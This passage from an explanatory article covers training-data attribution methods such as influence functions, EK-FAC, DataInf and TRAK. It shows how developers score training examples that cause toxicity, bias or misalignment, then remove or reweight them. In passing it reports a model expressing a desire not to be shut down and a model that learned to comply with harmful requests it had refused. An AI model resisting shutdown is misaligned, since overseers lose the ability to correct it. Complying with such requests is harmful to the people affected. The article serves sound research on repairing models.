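# Using training-data attribution to choose which examples to remove or reweight for a more trustworthy model

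## What does it mean to trace untrustworthy behaviour to training examples?

Training-data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a model. The mathematics comes from 1970s statistics, and machine-learning researchers have applied it to neural networks since the late 2010s. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes its use on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one case, the largest model expressed a desire not to be shut down, and the training passages with the highest estimated influence on that response dealt with survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs.

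Most work of this kind aims to explain a model's behaviour, but developers could also use the same attribution scores to fix it. If a model produces insults or repeats falsehoods, and attribution can identify the training examples that taught it to, developers could remove, down-weight or correct those examples and retrain the model.

### How a language model learns

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. For one piece of text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a few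 examples and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on them.

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a far smaller set of prompts paired with desired responses. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In one version, the developer trains a second model to predict these preferences and uses its ratings as a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A "training example" may be a document, a prompt with its response, or a preference pair.

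A model can pick up bad behaviour at any stage of training. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how the open model OLMo 2 7B learned, during preference training with DPO, to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Reading through the data is a poor way to find the cause of such a change. Ai2, which publishes the OLMo models, quotes Goodfire's researchers as comparing a preference dataset to a program whose instructions nobody can simply inspect.

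### What trust metrics measure

A trust metric is a number that summarises one kind of trustworthy or untrustworthy behaviour. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used a typical set. For toxicity, they gave each model sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark and sampled five continuations of each. An automatic classifier rated every continuation from 0 to 1, and the metric was the worst rating for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. For bias, they showed the model 1,152 stereotyped statements about demographic groups and counted how often it agreed. For truthfulness, they measured the share of 817 multiple-choice questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark that the model answered correctly. Lower scores are better for toxicity and bias, and higher scores are better for truthfulness.

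### The counterfactual question

Saying that a training example is responsible for a model's toxicity is a counterfactual claim about how the toxicity metric would change if the model had been trained without that example, or with more weight on it.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a training example's influence has no definite value until we specify the behaviour to measure, the change to the example, and the training process that turns the changed data into a new model. The paper tests this on a small image classifier for which the counterfactual models could be computed exactly. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight. Because both rankings were exact, approximation error could not explain the difference.

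Retraining the model without each example in turn is the obvious way to measure each one's effect, but it takes too much compute even for small datasets. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned models on 5,900 examples of harmful advice, so leaving out each in turn would take 5,900 runs. One run per example would not be enough, because two runs on identical data differ in their random starting values and the order of the examples. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for every filtered dataset they tested. At that rate the experiment would need 70,800 runs, and 12 repeats may still be too few to detect the effect of one example among thousands. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, call retraining once per example infeasible for large language models and cite its sensitivity to random variation between runs as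 a further problem.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if a training example were removed or reweighted, without retraining the model. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to work by Frank Hampel in 1974 and Louis Jaeckel in 1972 in robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd observations can distort an estimate. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg extended it for regression, on datasets as small as 24 observations. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning.

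Their starting point is a model whose parameters θ minimise the average loss on the training data. Suppose that one example z now counts for slightly more. The old parameters are no longer the best ones, and the new optimum lies a short distance away. The formula gives the rate at which a quantity of interest changes as the optimum moves:

score(z) = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f is the target function, a differentiable stand-in for the trust metric. The formula needs one because a metric such as a count of toxic answers has no useful gradient. For language models, f is usually the log-probability of chosen responses.

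The factors are easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's loss. Training moves the parameters against that gradient, hence the minus sign. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, allows a large movement in directions where the loss curves little and a small one where it curves sharply. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the resistance of the other training points. The last factor, ∇f, converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the target function. The superscript ᵀ means that we multiply ∇f and the parameter movement entry by entry and add up the results.

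The derivation of the score starts at the original optimum, where the gradient of the average loss is zero. Extra weight ε on z adds ε∇L(z) to the gradient, and moving the parameters by a small amount Δ adds about HΔ. The total must be zero again at the new optimum, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z). Taking the dot product with ∇f and dividing by ε gives the score.

Because ∇f and H⁻¹ are the same for every training example, a researcher can compute their product once and then needs only one gradient per example. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion rows and columns, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC.

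From here on, a positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the target function, and a negative score means that more weight lowers it. Whether a positive score is desirable depends on the target. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) uses the log-probability of toxic completions as its target, so examples with high positive scores are candidates for removal. If the target were the log-probability of true answers, the candidates would be examples with strongly negative scores.

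Published papers use different sign conventions for influence scores. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions* measures the effect of reducing the weight on training examples, which reverses the sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the test loss, as Koh and Liang do, but puts a minus sign in front of the result. A reader who uses the wrong convention would delete the examples that were helping.

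### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model has a single parameter θ, its guess at a typical value. If the loss on a data point z is ½(z − θ)², the average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4. Let the target function be θ itself, so that the score shows how each point affects the mean.

The gradient of the target and the second derivative of the loss are both 1. The gradient of the loss on the point 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so its score is −(1 × 1 × −6) = 6. The positive sign is correct, since more weight on the 10 raises the mean. Each of the four points contributes a quarter of the average loss, so removing one changes its weight by −¼. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 10 changes the mean by 6 × (−¼) = −1.5. The true change is −2, since the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

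The score is a slope measured at the current weights, whereas removing an example is a finite step along a curve, so the prediction can differ from the actual effect even though the arithmetic is correct. The table compares the predicted and actual effects of four ways of changing the same training point.

| Change to the point 10 | Predicted change in the mean | True change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | −1.50 | −2.00 |
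| Halve its weight | −0.75 | −0.86 |
| Double its weight | +1.50 | +1.20 |
| Replace it with a 4 | −1.50 | −1.50 |

The smaller reduction in weight gives the smaller error. Replacing the point gives no error in this case, because the dataset keeps its size and the loss keeps its curvature. The scores also rank the points 1, 2 and 3 correctly. They are −3, −2 and −1, and when the points are removed one at a time, removing 1 changes the mean most and removing 3 changes it least. For the mean of n numbers, the predicted change from removing a single point is (n − 1)/n of the true change. That is three-quarters here and nearly all of the true change in a dataset of thousands, although the error grows again when many points are removed at once.

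The derivation assumes that the loss has one lowest point and that the model has reached it. Neither is normally true of neural networks. Koh and Liang tested how much this matters by removing single examples and retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small neural network that had not finished converging, they added a correction term to the Hessian, and the predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.86. This result is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, so it is weak evidence about models a million times larger.

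They also traced a model's fault to its training examples. From the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, they deleted 20 of the 24 children under ten, choosing only children who had not been readmitted to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted. A model trained on these records to predict readmission misjudged many children in the test data. Its learned coefficients did not clearly reveal the reason, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when they computed influence scores for a randomly chosen misjudged child, the scores of the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as large as the next largest.

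### Removing, reweighting and rewriting

Once a developer has a list of suspect examples, they can remove them before the next training run or reweight them, which means keeping them but multiplying their loss by some factor. Removal is equivalent to a factor of zero. The factor can also be negative, as when Coalson and colleagues trained models to assign lower probability to the tokens that their scores had flagged.

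Rewriting keeps an example's input and replaces its label or response. Koh and Liang treat this as moving weight from the old version to the new one, so the predicted effect is the new version's score minus the old version's, divided by the number of training examples. The developer therefore has to know what the better response is and score it too. In a test on spam filtering, they flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails and simulated a person checking emails one by one and correcting the wrong labels. The filter recovered its accuracy after fewer checks when the person chose emails by influence score than when they chose by highest loss or at random.

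### From a score to a tested change

For language models, the procedure has seven steps. Paulo and colleagues illustrate each step in their work on bad career advice. Models fine-tuned on such advice also give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

1. Choose a trust metric. Theirs was the share of answers to 44 prompts that an automated judge rated below 3 on a scale from 0 to 9.
2. Build a query set, the prompts and responses that define the target function. They drew ten answers to each prompt from the misaligned model and weighted each answer by how far its rating lay from the average for that prompt. Good and bad answers thus enter with opposite signs, and features common to both, such as being in English, largely cancel.
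3. Compute an influence score for every training example.
4. Rank the examples by score.
5. Intervene. In one test they removed the 20% of examples that scored as most responsible for misaligned answers.
6. Retrain with the same recipe on the changed data.
7. Compare the result with a random-removal control, a model retrained after the deletion of equally many examples chosen at random.

Removing the top-ranked fifth of the examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 45% to about 40%, while removing a random fifth barely changed it. The random comparison is needed because less fine-tuning data might by itself weaken the behaviour.

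The control must delete as many examples as the filter does. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests a different kind of filter, based on forecasts of what each example will teach. An early control deleted about twice as many rows as the filter, so the effect of which rows were deleted couldn't be separated from the effect of how many. When both deleted 244 rows, the filter beat random deletion on two models and lost to it on GPT-4.1. Retraining is the only way to confirm that a ranking has identified the examples responsible for a behaviour. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found that filtering and retraining had very little effect on most of the behaviours they targeted in OLMo's fine-tuning data.

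### How attribution differs from filtering by content

Developers already clean training data more simply, by running a keyword list or a classifier over the text and deleting whatever it flags. This can work well. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content out of pretraining data and found this highly effective at removing medical ability, with little compute needed at scale. In their case, the unwanted ability and the text that teaches it share a subject, so the text's content is a good predictor of its effect on the model.

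A content filter rates the text alone, whereas an influence score estimates the text's effect on one behaviour of one model. A filter can therefore pass text that strongly affects the behaviour, or flag text that barely affects it. Koh and Liang found a similar mismatch in an image experiment, where some of the training pictures that most helped a network recognise a fish were pictures of dogs. Sindlinger and colleagues tested for this mismatch in language models by training them with and without the sentences that carry a particular grammatical pattern or fact. The examples with high influence scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

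Conversely, plainly harmful text can matter little. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and responses, rated all the bad advice in the main experiments of Paulo and colleagues as unsafe, yet some of it contributed much more to misalignment than the rest. In a further test with equal parts good and bad advice, WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the influence scores. Filtering by influence scores nevertheless changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. However, attribution needs a trained model and a gradient for every example, while a content filter can run before training begins.

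## How is an example's effect on a trust metric estimated?

An influence score needs a target function to stand in for the trust metric, because the metric itself usually has no useful gradient. A toxicity metric, for instance, depends on text sampled from the model. A very small change in the parameters slightly shifts the token probabilities but normally leaves the sampled text, and therefore the metric, unchanged. The estimate of an example's effect on the metric can be wrong because the target is a poor substitute for the metric, or because the example's effect on the target is estimated inaccurately.

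### Choosing the target function

The simplest target is the average log-likelihood of a set of unwanted responses:

f(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ log p(cₖ | xₖ; θ)

Here xₖ is a prompt, cₖ is an unwanted completion of it, and K is the number of pairs in the query set. For toxicity, Coalson and colleagues took prompts and completions from RealToxicityPrompts and kept the pairs whose completion a classifier rated as toxic. They had first tried to generate toxic completions with the model under study, but it produced few, and those lacked variety.

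Any training text that improves a model's English also makes a fluent insult more probable, so this target measures fluency as well as toxicity. Coalson and colleagues found that the documents with the highest scores often contained common harmless tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the". To correct for this, they added a second query set of non-toxic completions and subtracted its average gradient from the toxic one, so that whatever the two sets shared would cancel. The subtraction adds almost no compute because it happens once, before they score any training text.

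Accidental differences between the two sets do not cancel. If the toxic completions came from political arguments and the harmless ones from recipes, the target would partly measure politics. The cleanest contrast is a pair of texts that differ only in the property of interest, such as the grammatical pair "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", which Sindlinger and colleagues compared. They ranked training sentences by influence on the correct sentence alone, and again by the difference in influence between the correct and incorrect sentences. The two rankings were fairly similar for facts and for two of the four grammatical patterns. For reflexive pronouns, and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, ranking by the correct sentence alone did not place the relevant training sentences near the top. It is much harder to write a toxic and a harmless response that differ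 only in toxicity.

Another approach, which Paulo and colleagues used for their harmful-advice models, is to weight the model's own responses by a judge's ratings. The rating of a fixed sample has no gradient, but the average rating over all the responses a model might give does have one. If r(y) is the rating of response y,

∇E[r(y)] = E[(r(y) − b) ∇log p(y)]

where E is the average over the model's responses and b is any constant. Subtracting b leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1, but a well-chosen b makes an estimate from a few samples less noisy. The usual choice is the average rating for the prompt. Three answers rated 1, 2 and 9 have an average of 4, so their log-probabilities get weights of −3, −2 and +5.

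*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source attribution library that supports this recipe, which the paper takes from a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. Nobody has to write an ideal answer, and the target stays close to the metric. The recipe does need a model that misbehaves at least occasionally, because if every sampled answer to a prompt gets the same rating, all the weights are zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

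A query set can also fit the evaluation questions too closely, so that the scores identify training examples that matter for those questions but not for the behaviour in general. Paulo and colleagues checked for this by building the target from half of their evaluation questions and testing the retrained models on all of them. Filtering gave much the same results.

### EK-FAC influence functions

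Once the target is chosen, the remaining difficulty is computing the inverse Hessian in the influence formula. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC makes the computation manageable with a few approximations, which researchers first developed to speed up training.

EK-FAC starts by ignoring interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the Hessian per layer. Within a layer, each token's gradient is the product of the layer's input vector and the gradient vector that arrives at its output. If these two vectors are statistically independent, the block factors into two small matrices, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other how the output gradients do. In the example above, each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Inverting both is enough to invert the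 whole block. These steps make up K-FAC. The "E" refers to a correction that uses another pass over the training data to re-estimate the curvature along each axis defined by the two matrices.

Researchers also add a small positive number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, because the formula breaks down where the curvature is zero or negative. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) shows that damping multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature h by h/(h + λ), so directions with curvature much smaller than λ almost drop out of the score. Damping makes the calculation stable, but the score no longer estimates exactly the effect of leaving an example out.

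Estimating these effects takes a lot of compute. Coalson and colleagues report that scoring one billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes 145 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Much of the compute in any method of this kind goes to calculating a gradient for every training example, which Choe and colleagues compare to a full pass of training. Their method, LoGra, compresses the input and output-gradient vectors before combining them, so the full gradient never has to be held in memory. A developer can store the compressed gradients and reuse them for new targets. With an eight-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens, LoGra's throughput was up to 6,500 times that of EK-FAC. TrackStar, a related method, also compresses the gradients, estimates curvature from their average products, and scales every gradient to the same length.

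The size of the model is no longer the main obstacle. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that runs several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four GPUs. It is less clear how much the more elaborate approximations improve accuracy. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction and used plain K-FAC. K-FAC beat TrackStar at finding relevant sentences for all four grammatical patterns, while TrackStar did best on facts.

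### DataInf

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoid the large matrix inversion with a shortcut. They first replace the Hessian of each layer with an average over training examples, in which each example contributes a simple matrix built from its own gradient. The correct procedure is to average these matrices and then invert the result. DataInf inverts each one and averages the inverses, which is easy because each inverse has a known formula. The score of training example k is then

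score(k) = Σₗ (1/λₗ) [ (1/n) Σᵢ (vₗ·gᵢ)(gᵢ·gₖ) / (λₗ + gᵢ·gᵢ) − vₗ·gₖ ]

where l runs over layers, i runs over the n training examples, gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss in that layer, vₗ is the gradient of the target, and λₗ is the damping. Every term is a dot product of two gradients. The last term compares the target directly with example k. The sum over i corrects for directions that other training examples share with both.

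Swapping the two operations introduces an error. For example, the inverse of the average of 1 and 3 is 0.5, but the average of their inverses is 0.67. Kwon and colleagues prove that the error in each layer grows no faster than the square of the layer's number of parameters. The error is therefore likely to be small when layers have few trainable parameters, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains small matrices added to its layers. The error also shrinks when the damping is large compared with the gradients, but so does the correction, leaving little more than the direct comparison.

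DataInf's computation and memory for each layer grow in proportion to the number of parameters, while the exact formula's memory grows with the square of that number and its computation with the cube. In tests on a RoBERTa language model with LoRA matrices of rank 1, 2 and 4, DataInf tracked the exact formula better than an iterative method or a plain dot product did, though less closely as the rank rose. Paulo and colleagues trained at rank 32, well outside that range. The exact formula in these tests adds damping and treats layers separately, so agreement with it does not show agreement with retraining. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) cites a study that found DataInf and two other estimators performed poorly at detecting harmful data.

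### Gradient similarity

The gradient method that needs the least compute leaves out the Hessian. Suppose a model takes one training step on example z alone, with step size η. The parameters change by −η∇L(z), so the target changes by about −η∇f·∇L(z). TracIn (2020) adds up these dot products over several saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. It does not account for how the other training examples offset or reinforce the change.

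Many researchers now simplify it further. Paulo and colleagues used only the last checkpoint, compressed the gradients with a random matrix, and replaced the dot product with cosine similarity, which divides out the lengths of the two gradients. Without that division, a few examples with unusually large gradients can dominate the ranking. However, the division also inflates the scores of very short texts. When Sindlinger and colleagues looked up the most influential sentences for facts, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

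Leaving out the Hessian seems to matter more in some settings than in others. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three methods on models trained from scratch, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. In the fine-tuning experiments of Paulo and colleagues, EK-FAC did only slightly better than cosine similarity, and they switched to cosine similarity to study ten further models because it was much faster.

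### Datamodels and TRAK

Datamodels treat attribution as a regression problem. A researcher trains models on many random subsets of the data and records the trust metric for each model. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the metric from which examples were in the subset, and each example's coefficient is its score. Because the scores come from actual retraining, the method doesn't require a Hessian or assume that training has converged, but it does assume that the effects of examples add up. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) call datamodels an "oracle" for attribution in *TRAK*, but good estimates take thousands of training runs.

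TRAK needs only a handful of trained models. It replaces the neural network with a linear approximation in which each example's gradient serves as its list of features. A random projection shortens these lists while roughly preserving their dot products. The problem then resembles logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had a good formula for the effect of deleting a point. TRAK applies that formula, averages the scores over several models trained on different random subsets, and sets the smallest scores to zero. On image classifiers and a small language model, it was about as accurate as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. Training even a handful of large language models is expensive, however, and the random projection is the part of TRAK still used most. Bergson offers it as one way to compress gradients for other methods.

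Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) take a different approach to learning from retrained models in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*. They fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each, then trained a small text encoder, AirRep, to predict which of two subsets would help more with a given test example. The retraining takes a lot of compute upfront, but afterwards the encoder scores new text nearly a hundred times faster than gradient methods.

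### Differentiating through training

An influence function uses only the finished model. MAGIC, a method from 2025, works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how the final value of the target depends on the weight given to each example. It doesn't assume that the model has reached a minimum. SOURCE is a related method that takes less compute. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

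Both methods need checkpoints from the training run. For open models whose developers publish only the final parameters, such as Llama and Qwen, researchers can therefore apply them only to fine-tuning runs they carry out themselves. MAGIC also scales poorly to many separate targets. This matters less for repairing a model than for explaining individual answers, because a developer repairing a model can combine a whole query set into one target. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full differentiation that the budget allows, and they identify filtering safety-relevant data as a case where the extra accuracy may be worth the added computation.

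### Bayesian influence functions

Bayesian influence functions replace the inverse Hessian with sampling. They consider many parameter settings around the trained one, with probability proportional to e raised to minus the total training loss, so that settings with lower loss are more common. If the target tends to be high wherever the loss on example z is low, more weight on z should raise the target. The score is therefore minus the covariance of the two:

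score(z) = −Cov(f(θ), L(z; θ))

For a quadratic loss, this matches the ordinary influence score apart from a constant factor. In the earlier example of estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the sampled values of θ would form a bell curve around 4 with a variance of ¼, and their covariance with the loss on the point 10 is −1.5. The method therefore predicts that doubling the weight of the 10 raises the mean by 1.5, as the influence function does.

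For a neural network, a researcher draws the samples by taking many noisy training steps from the final parameters, with a pull back toward those parameters. At each sample, they record the target and the loss on every training example. This avoids computing a gradient for each example, but the researcher has to run the model over the scored data for every sample. The estimate also depends on the step size and the strength of the pull, and too few samples give a noisy covariance.

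### Scoring by internal activations

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Some directions in the space of activations correspond to recognisable traits. Researchers can find such a direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate the activations of, say, malicious and ordinary responses. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) use the activation along such a direction v as the target function in *Concept Influence*. They argue that a target built from a single response favours training texts with similar wording, while a direction captures the trait itself.

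They then show how faster methods follow from this one by successive approximations. First they drop the Hessian. Next they ignore how the parameters affect the activations, which leaves a comparison between v and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. They approximate that gradient, up to a constant, by the difference between the activations for the training response y and for the response y′ that the model would have written itself:

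score ≈ v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The fastest version omits the model's own response, using v·a(x, y) alone, and took 57 seconds for 1,000 training examples. The version with the model's own responses took 142 seconds, and the full calculation took 1,170 seconds, about as long as an ordinary influence function.

Kowal and colleagues point out that, when y′ is omitted, a training response that expresses the trait strongly may still change the model little, because the model would have written something similar anyway. More generally, the fast scores measure how strongly a text expresses the trait, as the model represents it, more than they measure the effect of training on that text. They are therefore somewhere between attribution and a content filter. Even so, they often filtered misaligned data about as well as influence functions did.

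### Scoring with a smaller model

A developer can reduce the computation any of these methods needs by scoring examples with a small model, then using the scores to change a large model's training data. Coalson and colleagues cut their computing time from 145 hours to 7.5 by using a 160-million-parameter model and faster arithmetic.

Using a small model to estimate an example's effect on a large one works only if data affects both models in similar ways. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, ICLR 2025) tested this assumption by training language models of several sizes on ten different data sources and selections, then comparing their losses on six test sets. The loss of a 57-million-parameter model, which used 175 times less compute than the 760-million-parameter reference model, explained at least 97% of the variation in the reference model's loss on four test sets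 and 89% on a fifth, but only 65% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The two models' losses stayed closely related even on some tasks where the small model did no better than guessing. An even smaller model, which used 370 times less compute than the reference model, also failed to track the reference model's loss on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark.

These are strong results, but they compare whole data sources, and a developer choosing what to delete has to compare individual examples within one source. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution scores across model sizes, but only on image classifiers. Scores from a model 1,000 times smaller predicted the large model's outputs almost as well as the large model's own scores did. None of their tests measured toxicity, bias or misalignment. In Paulo and colleagues' misalignment experiments, scores from one model worked to some extent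 for others, but each model's own scores worked best.

### Which layers to use

Researchers often save memory by using gradients from only some of a model's layers, but they disagree about which layers to use. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues recommended the first layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, because they found less cancellation there. Cancellation happens when training examples push a weight hard in opposite directions. The weight barely moves, yet each example still has a large gradient there and can get a large score.

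Vitel and Chhabra dispute both the recommendation and the reasoning. They added noise to the training data of eight language-understanding tasks, computed scores separately for different groups of layers, removed the 30% of examples that looked most harmful, and retrained. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds, on models of up to seven billion parameters. The middle attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, gave better results than the first layer, and the amount of cancellation did not reliably predict which layers would work. Adding raw scores across layers lets one layer with large gradients dominate the total. Ranking the examples by each layer's scores and then combining the ranks often worked better.

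Their experiments are broader than the earlier ones, but they concern corrupted data in classification tasks, so the best layers for tracing toxicity or misalignment could be different. Choosing layers matters less when a developer fine-tunes with LoRA, because the added matrices are small enough to use all of them, as Paulo and colleagues did.

### Checking the scores

The standard test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced. A researcher picks random subsets of the training data and trains a model on each. For every subset, they add up the attribution scores of its examples to predict the target. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values. A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

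An attribution method can get a perfect linear datamodeling score and still misestimate the size of an effect, as the four-number example shows. The influence scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 are −3, −2, −1 and 6. Summing these scores within each of the four subsets of three numbers ranks the subsets' means correctly, so the linear datamodeling score is 1. Yet the influence function underestimates the effect of removing the 10 by a quarter.

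On real models, most methods are far from perfect even at ordering. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 and compared each method's predictions with the results of 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. Sun and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on a half-billion-parameter model. The table gives their scores, multiplied by 100, as an average over four datasets and separately for one of them, SafeRLHF, which contains responses labelled as safe or unsafe.

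| Method | What it compares | Average | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Gradients | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| LoGra | Compressed gradients with curvature | 18.5 | 26.8 |
| Last-layer activations | The model's internal state | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| TF-IDF | Shared words | 10.0 | 24.9 |
| GTE-Small | General-purpose text embeddings | 7.7 | 26.8 |
| AirRep | Embeddings trained for attribution | 26.2 | 46.1 |

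On the safety dataset, an off-the-shelf text embedding did as well as LoGra, and counting shared words came close. Gradients had a clear advantage on the other three datasets. This suggests that a method that doesn't use the model may work almost as well as gradients when safe and unsafe responses differ clearly in wording.

A test that takes less compute is to check whether a method can find known sources. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on short texts annotated with the facts they state, and checked how highly each method ranked the texts that state a given fact. BM25, a keyword-search formula, scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 means that a correct source always comes first. TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn 0.09. But removing TRAK's top-ranked texts and retraining lowered accuracy on the targeted facts by 34%, more than twice the drop from removing BM25's. It even lowered accuracy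 more than removing every text annotated as stating those facts.

The texts that state a fact can differ from those that cause a model to answer correctly. Sindlinger and colleagues found a likely reason. Among the sentences that K-FAC ranked as most influential for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", only 19% mentioned both entities, and 66% mentioned just one. Frequent mentions of Paris may make it a likely answer to any question about capitals. Results for grammar were similar. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". A retrieval test would count such sentences as errors even if they helped the model.

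A good linear datamodeling score does not guarantee a successful repair either. The score is computed on random subsets, in which helpful and harmful examples mostly balance out, whereas a developer deletes the examples at one end of the ranking. It also measures how well a method predicts the target function rather than the trust metric. For example, a method could perfectly predict changes in the log-likelihood of 10,000 toxic sentences even if how often the model produces toxic text barely changed.

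The retraining test measures the trust metric directly, but each result holds for one training recipe and one amount of removed data. To test more of the ranking, Paulo and colleagues also split their examples into ten equal groups by score and trained separate models on each group. To avoid so much retraining, Vitel and Chhabra proposed checking how many deliberately corrupted examples a ranking finds. That count predicted accuracy after filtering in their experiments. The shortcut is riskier for trust metrics, since WildGuard was better at detecting bad advice but was not a better filter.

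Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on text about hazardous biology and used MAGIC, an accurate estimator, to score individual tokens by their effect on a biosecurity test. To check the scores, they removed the top 10% of tokens and retrained the model. Its loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

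## Which preference data makes a chat model less trustworthy?

Preference data records which of two responses people liked better, but usually not whether that response was also true, unbiased or discreet. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues measured how training on such data, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), changes trust metrics. They proposed using influence scores to find the examples to remove.

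### What preference training did to five trust metrics

The researchers trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's HH dataset, a general collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on the preferred responses. They then trained one copy with DPO and another with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a model to get higher ratings from a reward model. Their reward model rated the human-preferred response higher in 69% of held-out pairs.

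The researchers tested the models before and after each stage for toxicity, bias, truthfulness, machine ethics and privacy. For ethics, they showed each model 983 descriptions of morally wrong actions and counted how often it denied that the action was wrong. For privacy, they gave it personal details such as a phone number, told it to keep them private, and then asked for them.

| Trust metric | Average change | When most of it happened |
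|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | 31% better | Throughout |
| Stereotypical bias | 150% worse | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Truthfulness | 25% worse | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Privacy leakage | 12% worse | PPO or DPO |
| Toxicity | Negligible | Small rise in fine-tuning, then a small fall |

These are relative changes. In the ethics test, for example, the average error rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and to 40.3% with DPO.

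The preference data may explain the toxicity result. An automatic classifier rated 5.7% of the preferred responses as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred responses and so teaches some toxicity, while PPO and DPO learn from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses.

Li and colleagues suggest that bias rose because people's preference for helpful responses made the models sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. Sycophancy could also explain the improvement in ethics. Both tests use yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is always the biased answer on the bias test and the correct answer on the ethics test. A model that said "yes" more often would therefore do worse on bias and better on ethics without any change in its moral judgement. If that happened, removing the examples that raise the bias score could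 also undo the gain in ethics.

### Scoring examples at each training stage

Li and colleagues used DataInf to compute the influence scores, with a different loss for each stage. For supervised fine-tuning, they used the ordinary language-modelling loss on the preferred response, averaged over its tokens.

PPO is harder to handle because it trains the language model on responses that the model generates itself. The preference pairs affect the model only through the reward model, so Li and colleagues scored each pair by its effect on the reward model. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

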